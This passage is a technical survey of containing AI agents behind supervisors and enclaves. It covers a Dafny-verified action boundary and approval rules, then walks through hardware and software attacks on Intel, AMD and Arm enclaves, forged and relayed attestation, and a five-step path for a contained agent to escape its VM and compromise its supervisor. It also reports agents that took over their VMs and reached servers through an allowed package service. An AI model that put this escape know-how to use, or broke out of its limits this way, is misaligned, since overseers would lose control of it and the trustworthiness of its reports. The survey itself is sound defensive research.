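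To fail safe, Tracekit Box does not start without a signer, rejects all further requests if the signer stops responding, and shuts down the virtual machine if it loses a record it must keep. But the signer has to run on the same host, so an agent that took full control of that host could forge new records. Airlock's ledger is better protected because it runs in an enclave and sends its records to an outside service.

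The signer also controls which servers the agent may contact, but not what the agent may send them. An agent could therefore still reach other servers through an allowed package service, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory.

Tracekit Box passed 13 scripted tests, but nobody has yet tested it with a capable agent trying to get out. Automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real password to the wrong website while the signed record listed the right one, so a signed record can be wrong even if nobody has altered it.

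### A proof about the action boundary

A mathematical proof can rule out some flaws of this kind in the code that enforces a policy. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a small framework that turns a model's output into actions. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, which may return any action the framework's format can express. The policy has three rules: the agent may read files only in its workspace, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a limited number of steps. Let *s* be the system's state before a step, *a* the model's chosen action, *e* the resulting event at the boundary and *s′* the state afterwards. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), and the theorem is that this condition holds at every step for every possible sequence of actions.

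Dafny first checks that a simplified description of the framework obeys the policy whatever action arrives. It then checks that every step of the detailed version matches a step of the simplified one. Because the two versions also start in matching states, the detailed version obeys the policy in runs of any length. A more capable model can't find an action that breaks the policy, because this proof covers every action.

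The guarantee holds only if all the agent's outside effects pass through the verified framework. The proof doesn't cover flaws in Python, the operating system or the processor, and Dafny's checker and compiler remain part of the trusted computing base. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox.

The policy's author still has to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. The tool rule restricts only which tools the agent calls. If an email tool is on the allowlist, the agent can send private records to a stranger and the theorem still holds. If the list includes a tool that runs any shell command, the guarantee provides very little protection.

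The author also has to check that the formal policy matches what they intended. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs. In one test, a rule applied to a list that the modelled program never filled in, so the rule was true of the empty list and restricted nothing. It still passed all three automated checks designed to catch poor specifications.

### Which actions need a person's approval

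Someone must still decide what to release, either by writing a policy or by approving individual actions. Frequent approval requests work badly, since Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each permission prompt as they saw more of them. Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, but most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show how many harmful ones users let through. Letting a model decide helps, though Claude Code's automatic mode catches only about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

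Adding an operating-system sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox limits the damage an agent can do by reading files and changing its workspace, so the agent can do both without asking. People can then give more attention to the remaining decisions.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a rule for each type of action:

| Effect of the action | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
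| None outside | Reading a file | Go ahead |
| Reversible | Editing a private file that has a saved copy | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Placing a refundable order | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover from | Changing someone's access rights | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Labels alone don't reduce the number of approval prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rules would have triggered 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule that requires approval before every change. Most changes in those runs presumably affected outside services, where a label can't make an action reversible. Anthropic's sandbox reduced prompts because it limited what the actions could do.

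The labels are also hard to assign. When one author reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI's help, the reviewed rating matched the draft for only 75 and was stricter for 67.

Whether a web request is safe also depends on what the agent has already read. Waghmare and Sufi's system therefore asks for approval before a request that could send out data the agent has seen, even if the request only fetches a page. It would have asked before the harmful action in each of 29 recorded attacks, compared with 18 under the simple rule.

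The clinic's agent could therefore read appointments and draft its report without asking, as long as the system kept the old versions and blocked unapproved connections. A member of staff would check the text and recipients of each message before it went out, rather than just approve a request to use the messaging system. Someone should also read the report before relying on it, because a snapshot only helps restore an old figure once someone has noticed that the new one is wrong.

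## Software attacks on enclaves by the machine that hosts them

Airlock puts the supervisor in an enclave so that it survives if an agent takes over the host. This works only if the enclave really keeps the host out. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly got past the protections of Intel and AMD enclaves with software on the host, without tampering with the chips. For a supervisor, the damage depends on which guarantee fails:

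- An attacker who can *read* the enclave's memory gets the supervisor's passwords and keys, and sees the data passing through it.
- An attacker who can *change* the memory can rewrite the policy or disable the checks.
- An attacker who can *forge attestation* can convince outsiders that a machine is running an approved supervisor when it is running something else.

Reading can also lead to forgery if the memory contains a signing key, as it did in the best-known early case.

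### Foreshadow

In speculative execution, a processor saves time by predicting which instructions it will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its *caches* (small, fast stores of recently used data). Another program can sometimes use these traces to work out secrets.

Foreshadow, which Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues published in August 2018, read secrets from SGX enclaves on Intel's Core processors by using traces that speculative execution leaves in the processor's cache. The attacker had to run code on the same machine, but didn't need a flaw in the enclave's code and didn't always need control of the operating system. The researchers also extracted the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations, which let them pass off any program as a genuine enclave.

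Intel had made attestation signatures anonymous to protect users' privacy, so outsiders couldn't tell which machine had produced one. A key stolen from a single machine therefore cast doubt on signatures from all the others. Intel released processor updates, gave patched machines new attestation keys and removed the flaw from later chips.

### Memory routing on AMD processors

AMD's SEV-SNP relies on a security co-processor, a small separate processor on the chip that sets up the protection of each confidential virtual machine and signs its attestation. The host should not be able to influence this work, but host software can change some of the settings that control how data move around the chip. Researchers at ETH Zurich have found several ways to undermine the co-processor by changing these settings.

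The *RMPocalypse* attack (2025) broke SEV-SNP as it started up, on all three processor generations that support it (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the newest). The Fabricked attack (April 2026) let a malicious host read and change memory and forge attestation. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers confirmed Fabricked on Zen 5.

Fabricked needed control of the hypervisor and of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. Two later attacks needed only the hypervisor. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) forged attestation and switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which opens its memory to the host. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) gained the same access to the memory of a virtual machine that had passed attestation. Both papers report that their attacks worked every time.

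Mior became public in November 2026. It needs the most access: the hypervisor, the BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they made a malicious virtual machine's attestation describe a harmless one. An optional AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading the memory even in encrypted form did not prevent the attack.

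The table sets these attacks beside two others on SEV-SNP, StackWarp and Skyfall, which work differently.

| Attack | Control the attacker needs | Read memory | Changed memory | Forged attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Hypervisor | Only indirectly | Yes | Not reported |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
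| BreakFAST (May 2026) | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staleus (June 2026) | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Altered the protected record that attestation uses |
| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Hypervisor | Yes | No | No |

AMD has released fixes for all the routing attacks except Mior, for which the fix is only partly out. Mior is a separate flaw that the Fabricked fix didn't address. The Mior team tested only one Zen 5 chip and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. There are probably more flaws to find, since overlapping teams at one university found five ways to break the same product in 13 months.

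AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious some of these flaws are. In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD rates Staleus 4.0 out of 10, describes it as a threat to data integrity and says it requires precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde report complete access to memory and a 100% success rate on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 chip. Their account is more convincing because they demonstrated the attack and because a hostile host has plenty of control over timing.

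Severity scores are a poor guide for containment. They are lower when an attacker needs administrator rights, but an enclave around the supervisor is meant to protect it from an agent that already has those rights.

### Changing an enclave without reading it

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack of the same name in which host software corrupts a confidential virtual machine as it runs on an AMD Zen processor. The attacker never sees decrypted memory. But by changing how the virtual machine's software behaves, the attacker can steal keys and passwords or gain lasting control, according to the researchers' statement in SecurityWeek.

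A supervisor's secrets could therefore leak even if its memory stayed encrypted. AMD rated the flaw low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025.

### Data left in the processor

Skyfall, like Foreshadow, exploits data left in a processor's caches. *SKYFALL*, which describes work by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, explains that highly privileged software can recover data that AMD processors should keep from it. AMD catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-40671. The attack builds on a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025 and exploits gaps in their fixes.

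Skyfall recovered part of a confidential virtual machine's saved processor state and a disk-encryption key. The researchers had modified the test machine to make the key easier to capture, but they say a real attacker wouldn't need to. Skyfall can also read AMD's decrypted processor updates and some protected firmware memory. It doesn't change an enclave's memory or forge its attestation, but an attacker could still use it to steal passwords held by a supervisor.

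A host can also learn secrets from side effects such as power use and timing. AMD acknowledges that the PowerHooK attack extracted parts of encryption keys from SEV-SNP by measuring power consumption in software. AMD regards the attack as a new way to exploit known weaknesses and points to an SEV-SNP configuration that addresses the power readings.

AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a tool that lets the host track which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. AMD says its own threat model excludes such leaks, and advises developers to write *constant-time* code, whose running time doesn't depend on the secrets it handles. No firmware update will fix these leaks, so the supervisor's developers have to guard against them, at least in the code that handles keys.

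### Intel TDX and Arm CCA

Much of the public record on TDX comes from reviews that Intel took part in. In 2025, Google's researchers examined TDX with Intel's help and found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser problems. SecurityWeek reports that one of the vulnerabilities let an untrusted operator defeat all of TDX's guarantees. The flaw was in the feature that moves a running virtual machine to another server.

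According to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities*, the host could use this flaw to obtain all the decrypted contents of the virtual machine, even after the virtual machine had completed attestation. A customer who checked the attestation at the start would have had no warning. Intel (2026) rated the set of flaws as high severity and released firmware updates in February.

Microsoft's researchers also reviewed TDX. Intel reports that they investigated 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's core guarantee of a virtual machine's secrecy and integrity. The review focused on features added in version 1.5, including the one that moves virtual machines between servers. A supervisor rarely needs to move while it runs, so an operator could avoid some of this risk by leaving that feature off.

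Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD published over 50 advisories in November on more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

These findings don't show whether AMD or Intel makes the safer enclave, because the number of flaws found depends on how hard people looked as well as on the quality of the design. Academic teams built working attacks on AMD's processors, while Intel invited reviewers and gave them its source code.

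Arm CCA matters because Airlock depends on it. Schlüter and Shinde state that Staleus doesn't apply to CCA or TDX, because neither bases its trust on a co-processor like AMD's. But Giersfeld and colleagues call it an open question whether other platforms have flaws similar to BreakFAST, since Intel's and Arm's chips have co-processors and internal connections that nobody has fully studied in this context. CCA hardware wasn't on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock. Researchers therefore had little opportunity to attack finished products, so a short list of known attacks on CCA would be weak evidence that it is safe.

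### How far an agent would have to get

The researchers who attacked SEV-SNP started with control of the host. A cloud company has that control from the beginning, so if the aim is to keep data secret from the company, as it is in Omega, these attacks apply directly. A contained agent starts inside a *guest*, a virtual machine running on the host. To reach a supervisor in a separate enclave by this route, it would need to complete five steps:

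1. **Take over its own virtual machine.** OpenAI's agents did this twice on 9 July, so designers should assume that a capable agent can do it.
2. **Get from the guest to the host.** Dinaburg's agent did this when told to, although only on one computer.
3. **Control the hypervisor, and for some attacks the BIOS.** An agent that controls the host's kernel, and KVM with it, already has the access that BreakFAST, Staleus and Skyfall need. None of the earlier cases involved an agent changing a BIOS.
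4. **Break the enclave.** Researchers have done this, but none of the earlier cases involved an agent doing it.
5. **Use what it obtains before anyone stops it.** OpenAI's agents had more than two months, but an operator with better monitoring might leave far less time.

The second step has become more plausible since Dinaburg's test. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers read roughly 127 gigabytes of a server's memory from a virtual machine they controlled at the cloud company DigitalOcean. On their own server, they also changed the host kernel's memory from inside a guest.

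The attacker needed full control of the guest, and the host had to have an AMD processor and let virtual machines run other virtual machines. Linux developers merged a fix 12 days after hearing of the flaw, and DigitalOcean patched its servers. There are no reports of misuse, but also no guidance on detecting past attempts. An enclave on such a server should have remained unreadable, because the flaw exposed only what the host could access.

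Many escapes give an attacker data but not control. *Virtual-machine escape* (Root, 2025) describes an attack from ETH Zurich that used speculative execution to steal host data from inside a single guest. It affected AMD servers, including those with Zen 5, and one older Intel generation. Other researchers have used the processor flaw behind Foreshadow to take a web server's encryption key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. On Amazon's cloud they obtained only non-sensitive host data, because Amazon's hypervisor removes its own access to guests' sensitive data. An agent that can only read the host's memory hasn't completed the third step, although a stolen administrator's password might help it do so.

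Fabricked and Mior require control of the BIOS, which makes them considerably harder for an agent to use. They interfere with SEV-SNP as it starts up, so the agent would probably have to restart the server. Restarting it would stop the agent's own virtual machine, erase the supervisor's memory and quite possibly alert the operator. Attacks that need only the hypervisor are therefore more relevant to containment, even though Mior is the newest attack and lets an attacker do more than Skyfall does.

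The fourth step demands unusual expertise, but an agent might still manage it. Dinaburg's agent read research papers as it worked, and attacks on enclaves are also described in published papers. An agent that controls a host also has the hardware to practise on. However, its attempts may crash the server, and it would then lose the access it had gained.

Some agents could skip the early steps of an attack. A company that uses an agent to administer its servers gives it much of the access these attacks require. An outsider who has broken into the host could also help a hijacked agent running in one of the host's guests. In both cases the enclave is the main barrier protecting the supervisor, so flaws in the enclave matter much more than they would for an ordinary office agent.

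Even a flawed enclave can reduce the risk. If one in four agents that take over a host could also break the enclave (an invented figure), the enclave would still protect the supervisor from the other three. If the enclave fails, the supervisor is about as exposed as it would have been in an ordinary virtual machine on the same host. The Mior team similarly notes that its attack adds nothing against ordinary virtual machines, because they already trust the host.

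Forged attestation is an exception because it can harm people who would have been more careful without it. In the Airlock paper's example, a booking website requires proof that an agent is confined. If an agent can forge that proof, the website gives it access that it would otherwise have refused.

### Patches and proof of patching

The usual reply is that these flaws don't stay open for long. Researchers generally report them privately, and for several of the attacks on AMD the fix came out months before the details:

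| Attack | When AMD released the fix | When the attack became public |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Fabricked | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 12 May 2026 |
| Staleus | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
| Skyfall | Partly on 12 August 2026, with the rest planned for November | November 2026 |
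| Mior | Partly on 12 August 2026, with the rest planned for December | November 2026 |

The dates are for AMD's main server processors, and some embedded versions received fixes later. AMD shipped the fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus in the same firmware packages, so operators who installed them promptly were protected from all three attacks before any of them became public. Mior and Skyfall, however, both became public before the date by which AMD had planned to deliver all the fixes.

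A fix from AMD doesn't protect a server until the server's manufacturer has built it into a BIOS update and the operator has installed it. Large cloud companies can do this quickly. Google Cloud told customers in its *Security bulletins* that it had already dealt with Fabricked and they needed to do nothing. But when RMPocalypse became public, Microsoft was still working on a fix for its AMD-based confidential computing clusters, and the server maker Supermicro said affected motherboards needed a BIOS update (The Hacker News, 2025).

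Attestation lets a customer check whether the operator has installed the update. The processor's signed report includes its firmware version numbers, and the customer can refuse to trust a machine whose numbers are too low. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum version numbers for a server with the Fabricked fix, and AMD (2026) does the same for BreakFAST. The signing key depends on the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware shouldn't be able to sign a report with a newer version number.

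This check matters most when the operator is the adversary. A dishonest cloud company could keep a server on old firmware to use a known attack, and the customer would have no other way to find out. If the agent is the adversary and the operator is honest, the operator can install the update and use attestation to find any servers that were missed.

For an agent's supervisor, the check works best if it controls access to something valuable, such as passwords. A separate service could hold the passwords and release them only to an enclave with approved software and current firmware. A server that missed an update would then fail safe, because it would receive no passwords. The service should repeat the check regularly and issue short-lived passwords, because a supervisor may run for months and its firmware may become unsafe in that time.

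The check has gaps. AMD lists no attestation value for Staleus. A customer might infer that Staleus is fixed from the values for Fabricked and BreakFAST, since the fixes for all three came in the same packages, but AMD doesn't say in its advisory that this is reliable. The flaw in TDX's feature for moving virtual machines could take effect after attestation, so a single check at the start would have missed an attack even though the report was accurate at the time. An attacker who can forge attestation may also be able to defeat the check on a vulnerable machine.

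Patch levels also cover only the flaws the chip maker knows about. RMPocalypse affected every generation of processor that supported SEV-SNP, so until its discovery even a fully updated server was vulnerable. An agent that found a new flaw would have no reason to report it. A stolen password still works after a firmware update. After a serious flaw becomes public, an operator who suspects that someone has controlled the host should therefore replace every secret the supervisor held.

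Patching the ordinary software around the enclave may do more for containment, because an agent has to get through that software first. Developers introduced the KVM flaw while fixing another security problem, and it went unnoticed for nearly four years. The Linux kernel's security team rated its severity 8.8 out of 10, while the software company Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6. An operator who relied on the lower score might have delayed the fix. Operators could also remove the danger by turning off the feature for running virtual machines inside virtual machines, which an agent's sandbox seldom needs.

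## Physical attacks, forged attestation and relayed attestation

An operator can use attestation to find servers that missed a firmware update. For anyone outside the operator's company, attestation may be the only evidence that an agent has a supervisor. In the year from September 2025, researchers forged attestations with equipment costing $1,000 or less. Others found that a user could check a genuine attestation and still be connected to the wrong machine.

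### How attestation works

Suppose a booking website accepts orders only from agents that run behind an approved supervisor, as in the Airlock paper's example. The website can't inspect the customer's computer, so it asks for a signed description of it. Sakurai (2026) describes the standard procedure in *TEE Anchor*. In outline, it works like this:

1. As the enclave starts, trusted firmware computes a *measurement*, which is a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short number that changes if even one character of the software changes. The software in the enclave can't alter the stored measurement.
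2. The website sends a *challenge*, a random number it has never used before, and the enclave asks for a report that includes it.
3. The trusted part of the processor puts the measurement, the firmware version and the challenge into the report. It signs the report with an attestation key, which derives from a secret in the chip.
4. The website checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key back to the chip maker.
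5. The website compares the measurement and the firmware version with the values it expects. If they don't match, it refuses the order.

The challenge stops anyone from reusing an old report, because yesterday's report contains yesterday's number.

If every check succeeds, the checks show that a genuine chip started the expected software and signed the report after the website requested it. They don't show whether that software is any good, so a supervisor with a careless policy passes attestation as easily as one with a strict policy, as long as the website accepts its measurement. They also don't show whether the agent is honest, or whether an attacker has taken over the software since it started.

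The attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable Intel server can run it in a basement. When the engineer wrote, the resulting attestation looked exactly like one from a Google data centre. Until 2025 this seemed a minor gap, because people assumed that physically attacking a server required a well-equipped laboratory.

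### Keys taken from the memory connection

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before writing them to the computer's memory modules. On current servers this encryption is *deterministic*, meaning that the same data written to the same place always produce the same encrypted result. Someone who can watch the connection between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and can sometimes work out a secret from them.

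In September 2025, two teams published attacks on this connection that worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap extracted a key for signing SGX attestations in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to the Ritual engineer. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM affected both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP and could corrupt protected memory as well as expose it. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, the study's lead author said in a statement from KU Leuven.

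A month later, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts and describe it as within reach of a hobbyist. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

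On Intel's SGX and TDX, the keys used for attestation pass through main memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from a machine with Intel's top trust rating, which means it was fully updated. They could then sign a report describing any software, including software running outside an enclave. Refusing machines with outdated firmware works against many software attacks, but it would not have prevented this key extraction.

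The stolen key also undermined NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors, which relies on a confidential virtual machine to identify the computer a graphics processor belongs to. Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, so they passed the checks while running AI workloads with no protection. A customer who sends private data to a model on such a machine would wrongly believe nobody could read it.

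The result was narrower on AMD's newest servers, where the attack extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the key that AMD's chip uses for attestation. The program's keys leaked even though its code was constant-time, as is usually advised for avoiding leaks. AMD's optional feature for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor didn't help either, because it doesn't stop someone from watching the memory connection itself.

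### Old data that passes as new

*DDRop*, which researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, exploits a different weakness. The memory encryption on these servers doesn't guarantee *freshness*, so the processor can decrypt what it reads but can't tell whether it is the latest version. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone prevents a new entry, the old one still looks valid.

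The parts cost $159, and the device takes minutes to install. The attacker needs one brief visit, plus control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. The rest of the attack happens in software. Earlier devices for DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice, but this one runs at full speed.

On Intel's TDX, the team put a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then undid the changes. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. The victim kept running and its attestation did not change, so a customer who repeated the check would not have detected the attack.

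The team also started a virtual machine of its own and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a false description with its genuine key. TDX has an optional, stronger mode for protecting memory, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team demonstrated the debug-mode attack only in the weaker default mode. The stronger mode doesn't prevent the forged measurement. DDRop also breaks memory protection on SEV-SNP, but the team reports forged attestation only for TDX. (On AMD processors, software alone was enough to forge it, as XCA's *Mior* (2026) shows.)

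| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key for signing SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted keys that can sign any SGX or TDX report |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 for parts | Read a TDX machine's memory and forged its measurement |

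DDRop's figure excludes labour and research costs, and the others probably do too. Even so, money is no longer the obstacle, so a server's safety from these attacks depends almost entirely on who can get physical access to it.

### Whether physical access counts

Intel and AMD both reply that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) says that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed data when the attacker has physical access, so it didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It pointed customers to an optional integrity feature on newer processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel keeps the same position on the newer attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*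 (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations.

Intel had disclosed in its TDX white paper that TDX does not defend against the replay of memory through physical attacks, the gap that DDRop exploits. Large cloud companies also guard their buildings well. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control.

The researchers answer that confidential computing exists to protect data from the cloud provider, whose employees already have access to the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access as threats. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers made a similar list. Chuang and colleagues add that many blockchain projects let any computer join if its attestation is valid, wherever it is. On those networks,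 the person with physical access may be the one the system is supposed to guard against.

The chip makers are right about what their technical documents promise, but the researchers are right about what customers have come to expect. The industry encouraged that expectation. The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition lists the hardware's owner among the parties that a TEE keeps out, and the owner almost always has physical access to the machine.

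The catalogue leaves out these attacks, so an operator who tracks only catalogued flaws will find no entry for TEE.fail and no patch to install. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't update the encryption in existing processors, so affected machines will stay vulnerable until they are replaced.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

In a relay attack, the attacker presents a genuine attestation report from one machine as evidence about another. Users connect to an enclave over an encrypted connection, usually set up with TLS, the protocol that secures most websites. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report to this setup process. The report has to be *bound* to the connection, meaning that it contains something specific to that connection. Without a good binding, an attacker in the middle could show the user a report from a real enclave while receiving the user's data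 on another machine.

A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden modelled seven ways of binding the two and analysed them with ProVerif, an automated prover for security protocols. The methods used random numbers from the user, the server's public key, a value from early in the connection, or combinations of these. All seven send the report during the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on their encryption keys. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues conclude that all seven are insecure.

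The attacker needs a temporary private key that the enclave uses for the connection. Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) explains that in Cocos AI, one of the affected products, the attestation report is tied to that key but not to the connection. Whoever has the key can therefore relay the session, and the user's software accepts it. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

How much this matters depends on how hard the key is to get. Sakurai argues that an attacker would need a physical attack to get it from the better designs, but sets aside bugs in the software inside the enclave. That exclusion weakens the argument when it is applied to containing an agent, because an agent would probably look for a software bug first. Sardar and colleagues say the designs fail in practice even without physical access. One reason they give is that a key is only as secret as the random numbers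 used to generate it, and some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success.

Anjuna, a confidential computing vendor, objects in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* to headlines that declared the technology broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is correct, so developers can fix the problem without new chips. But the flaw can still lead a user to send a password to the wrong machine, even when the chip works correctly.

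Sardar and colleagues go too far when they conclude from severity scores that attested TLS is now one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They compare the 7.5 for their own finding with lower scores for Fabricked and Staleus, but TEE.fail has no score because the chip makers put it out of scope. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how companies classify flaws.

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and the public entry appeared in March 2026. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists no complete workaround, only ways to reduce the risk, such as keeping firmware current and checking every field of the attestation report. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names two large products affected by the problem, Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.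 In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered both vulnerable, while another vendor, Privasys, had moved to a different design.

That design attests after the handshake, once the two ends share a secret that the evidence can refer to. Sardar and colleagues urge all developers to adopt it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another remedy, called TLSLatch. It attests that the server's temporary key material for the connection came from inside the protected machine. It fails safe because it holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds, and developers don't have to change their applications.

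### What this means for containing an agent

An agent can't open a server and attach a device to the memory, so it would need a human accomplice with access to the right machine. If a company runs its own agent on its own guarded servers, TEE.fail and DDRop add very little to what the agent can do. The software attacks on enclaves and ordinary flaws in the virtual machine are more realistic worries there.

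Forged attestation is a more serious problem when the TEE must keep out its own operator. Nous Research relied on Intel's attestation to prove that no human could post from TEE_HEE's account. An operator with a stolen attestation key could run the same agent as an ordinary program, keep a copy of the password, and show the public equally convincing evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that Chuang and colleagues name the agent framework ElizaOS among the projects that lose their guarantees. ElizaOS relies on a service that checks Intel attestations on blockchains, and that service accepted a forged report.

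An operator might also forge evidence that an uncontained agent is contained. The operator would avoid the cost and delay of a supervisor while keeping the access that websites give to supervised agents. The booking website would receive evidence with a valid signature, a current firmware version and the right measurement.

The forger can also choose which machine to attack. If the website accepts any up-to-date Intel server, the forger can produce the false evidence with one compromised server anywhere in the world, but if it accepts only 50 known servers, the forger has to reach one of those.

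An agent could more plausibly carry out a relay attack than a physical attack, because relaying may not require physical access. Sardar (2026) gives AI agents as the motivating use case. The clearest danger is to a user who sets up an agent remotely. The user checks the supervisor's attestation and then sends the passwords the agent will need. If someone has relayed the connection, the passwords go to the wrong machine before the agent has done anything.

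With the booking website, the agent's side starts the connection and the website checks the agent's side. Sardar and colleagues analysed only users checking servers and make no claims about other arrangements. Their proof therefore doesn't show that the reverse case is unsafe, though it would be unwise to assume that it is safe.

Their paper also distinguishes attestation from what they call governability, which covers whether an agent's permissions still fit the task, whether someone is responsible for its actions, and whether anyone can intervene. They recommend treating a successful attestation as one input among several. The booking website, for example, could apply a spending limit to every agent, however good its evidence.

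None of these attacks weakens a supervisor running on an untampered machine, because the supervisor refuses forbidden requests whether or not anyone reads its attestation.

### Proving where a machine is

The lasting remedy would be better memory encryption. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers protected against repeated and replayed data, but chip makers gave up that protection when they increased protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues say that combining the protection with that much memory needs more research. Open hardware designed to resist physical attack is years away, according to the Ritual engineer.

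Until then, most proposals involve showing that a machine is in a building where strangers can't touch it. Each chip has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation or in the chip maker's certificates. Someone trustworthy can sign a statement that the chip with that identifier is in their care, and the verifier can check that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation or certificates.

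| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Only for SEV-SNP, and apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Only for SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, with its own certificates | The verifier must trust that organisation's security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a separate security module | Slower, with an extra component to attack |
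| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Costly checks and a majority vote for each addition |

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents Data Center Execution Assurance, which ties an enclave's attestation to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that works separately from the enclave, so that an attacker can't combine evidence from two machines. Getting that evidence takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. Sakurai's TEE Anchor leaves out the module and adds about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel's processors. It also covers Arm CCA, though Sakurai had to test that part on an emulator.

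A stolen attestation key is much less useful against a check that the chip is on a trusted organisation's list. The chip maker's certificate links the key to the chip it came from, so a forged report still carries that chip's identifier, which won't be on the list. The organisation can also remove a chip from the list as soon as it sells the server or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker.

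The check fails if the attacker works for the organisation or had access to the server before it was delivered. Sakurai treats both cases as out of scope, but suggests resetting a new machine's identity on arrival where the hardware allows it. A government order is harder to deal with. The Ritual engineer notes that US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records from a company and can forbid it to tell its customer.

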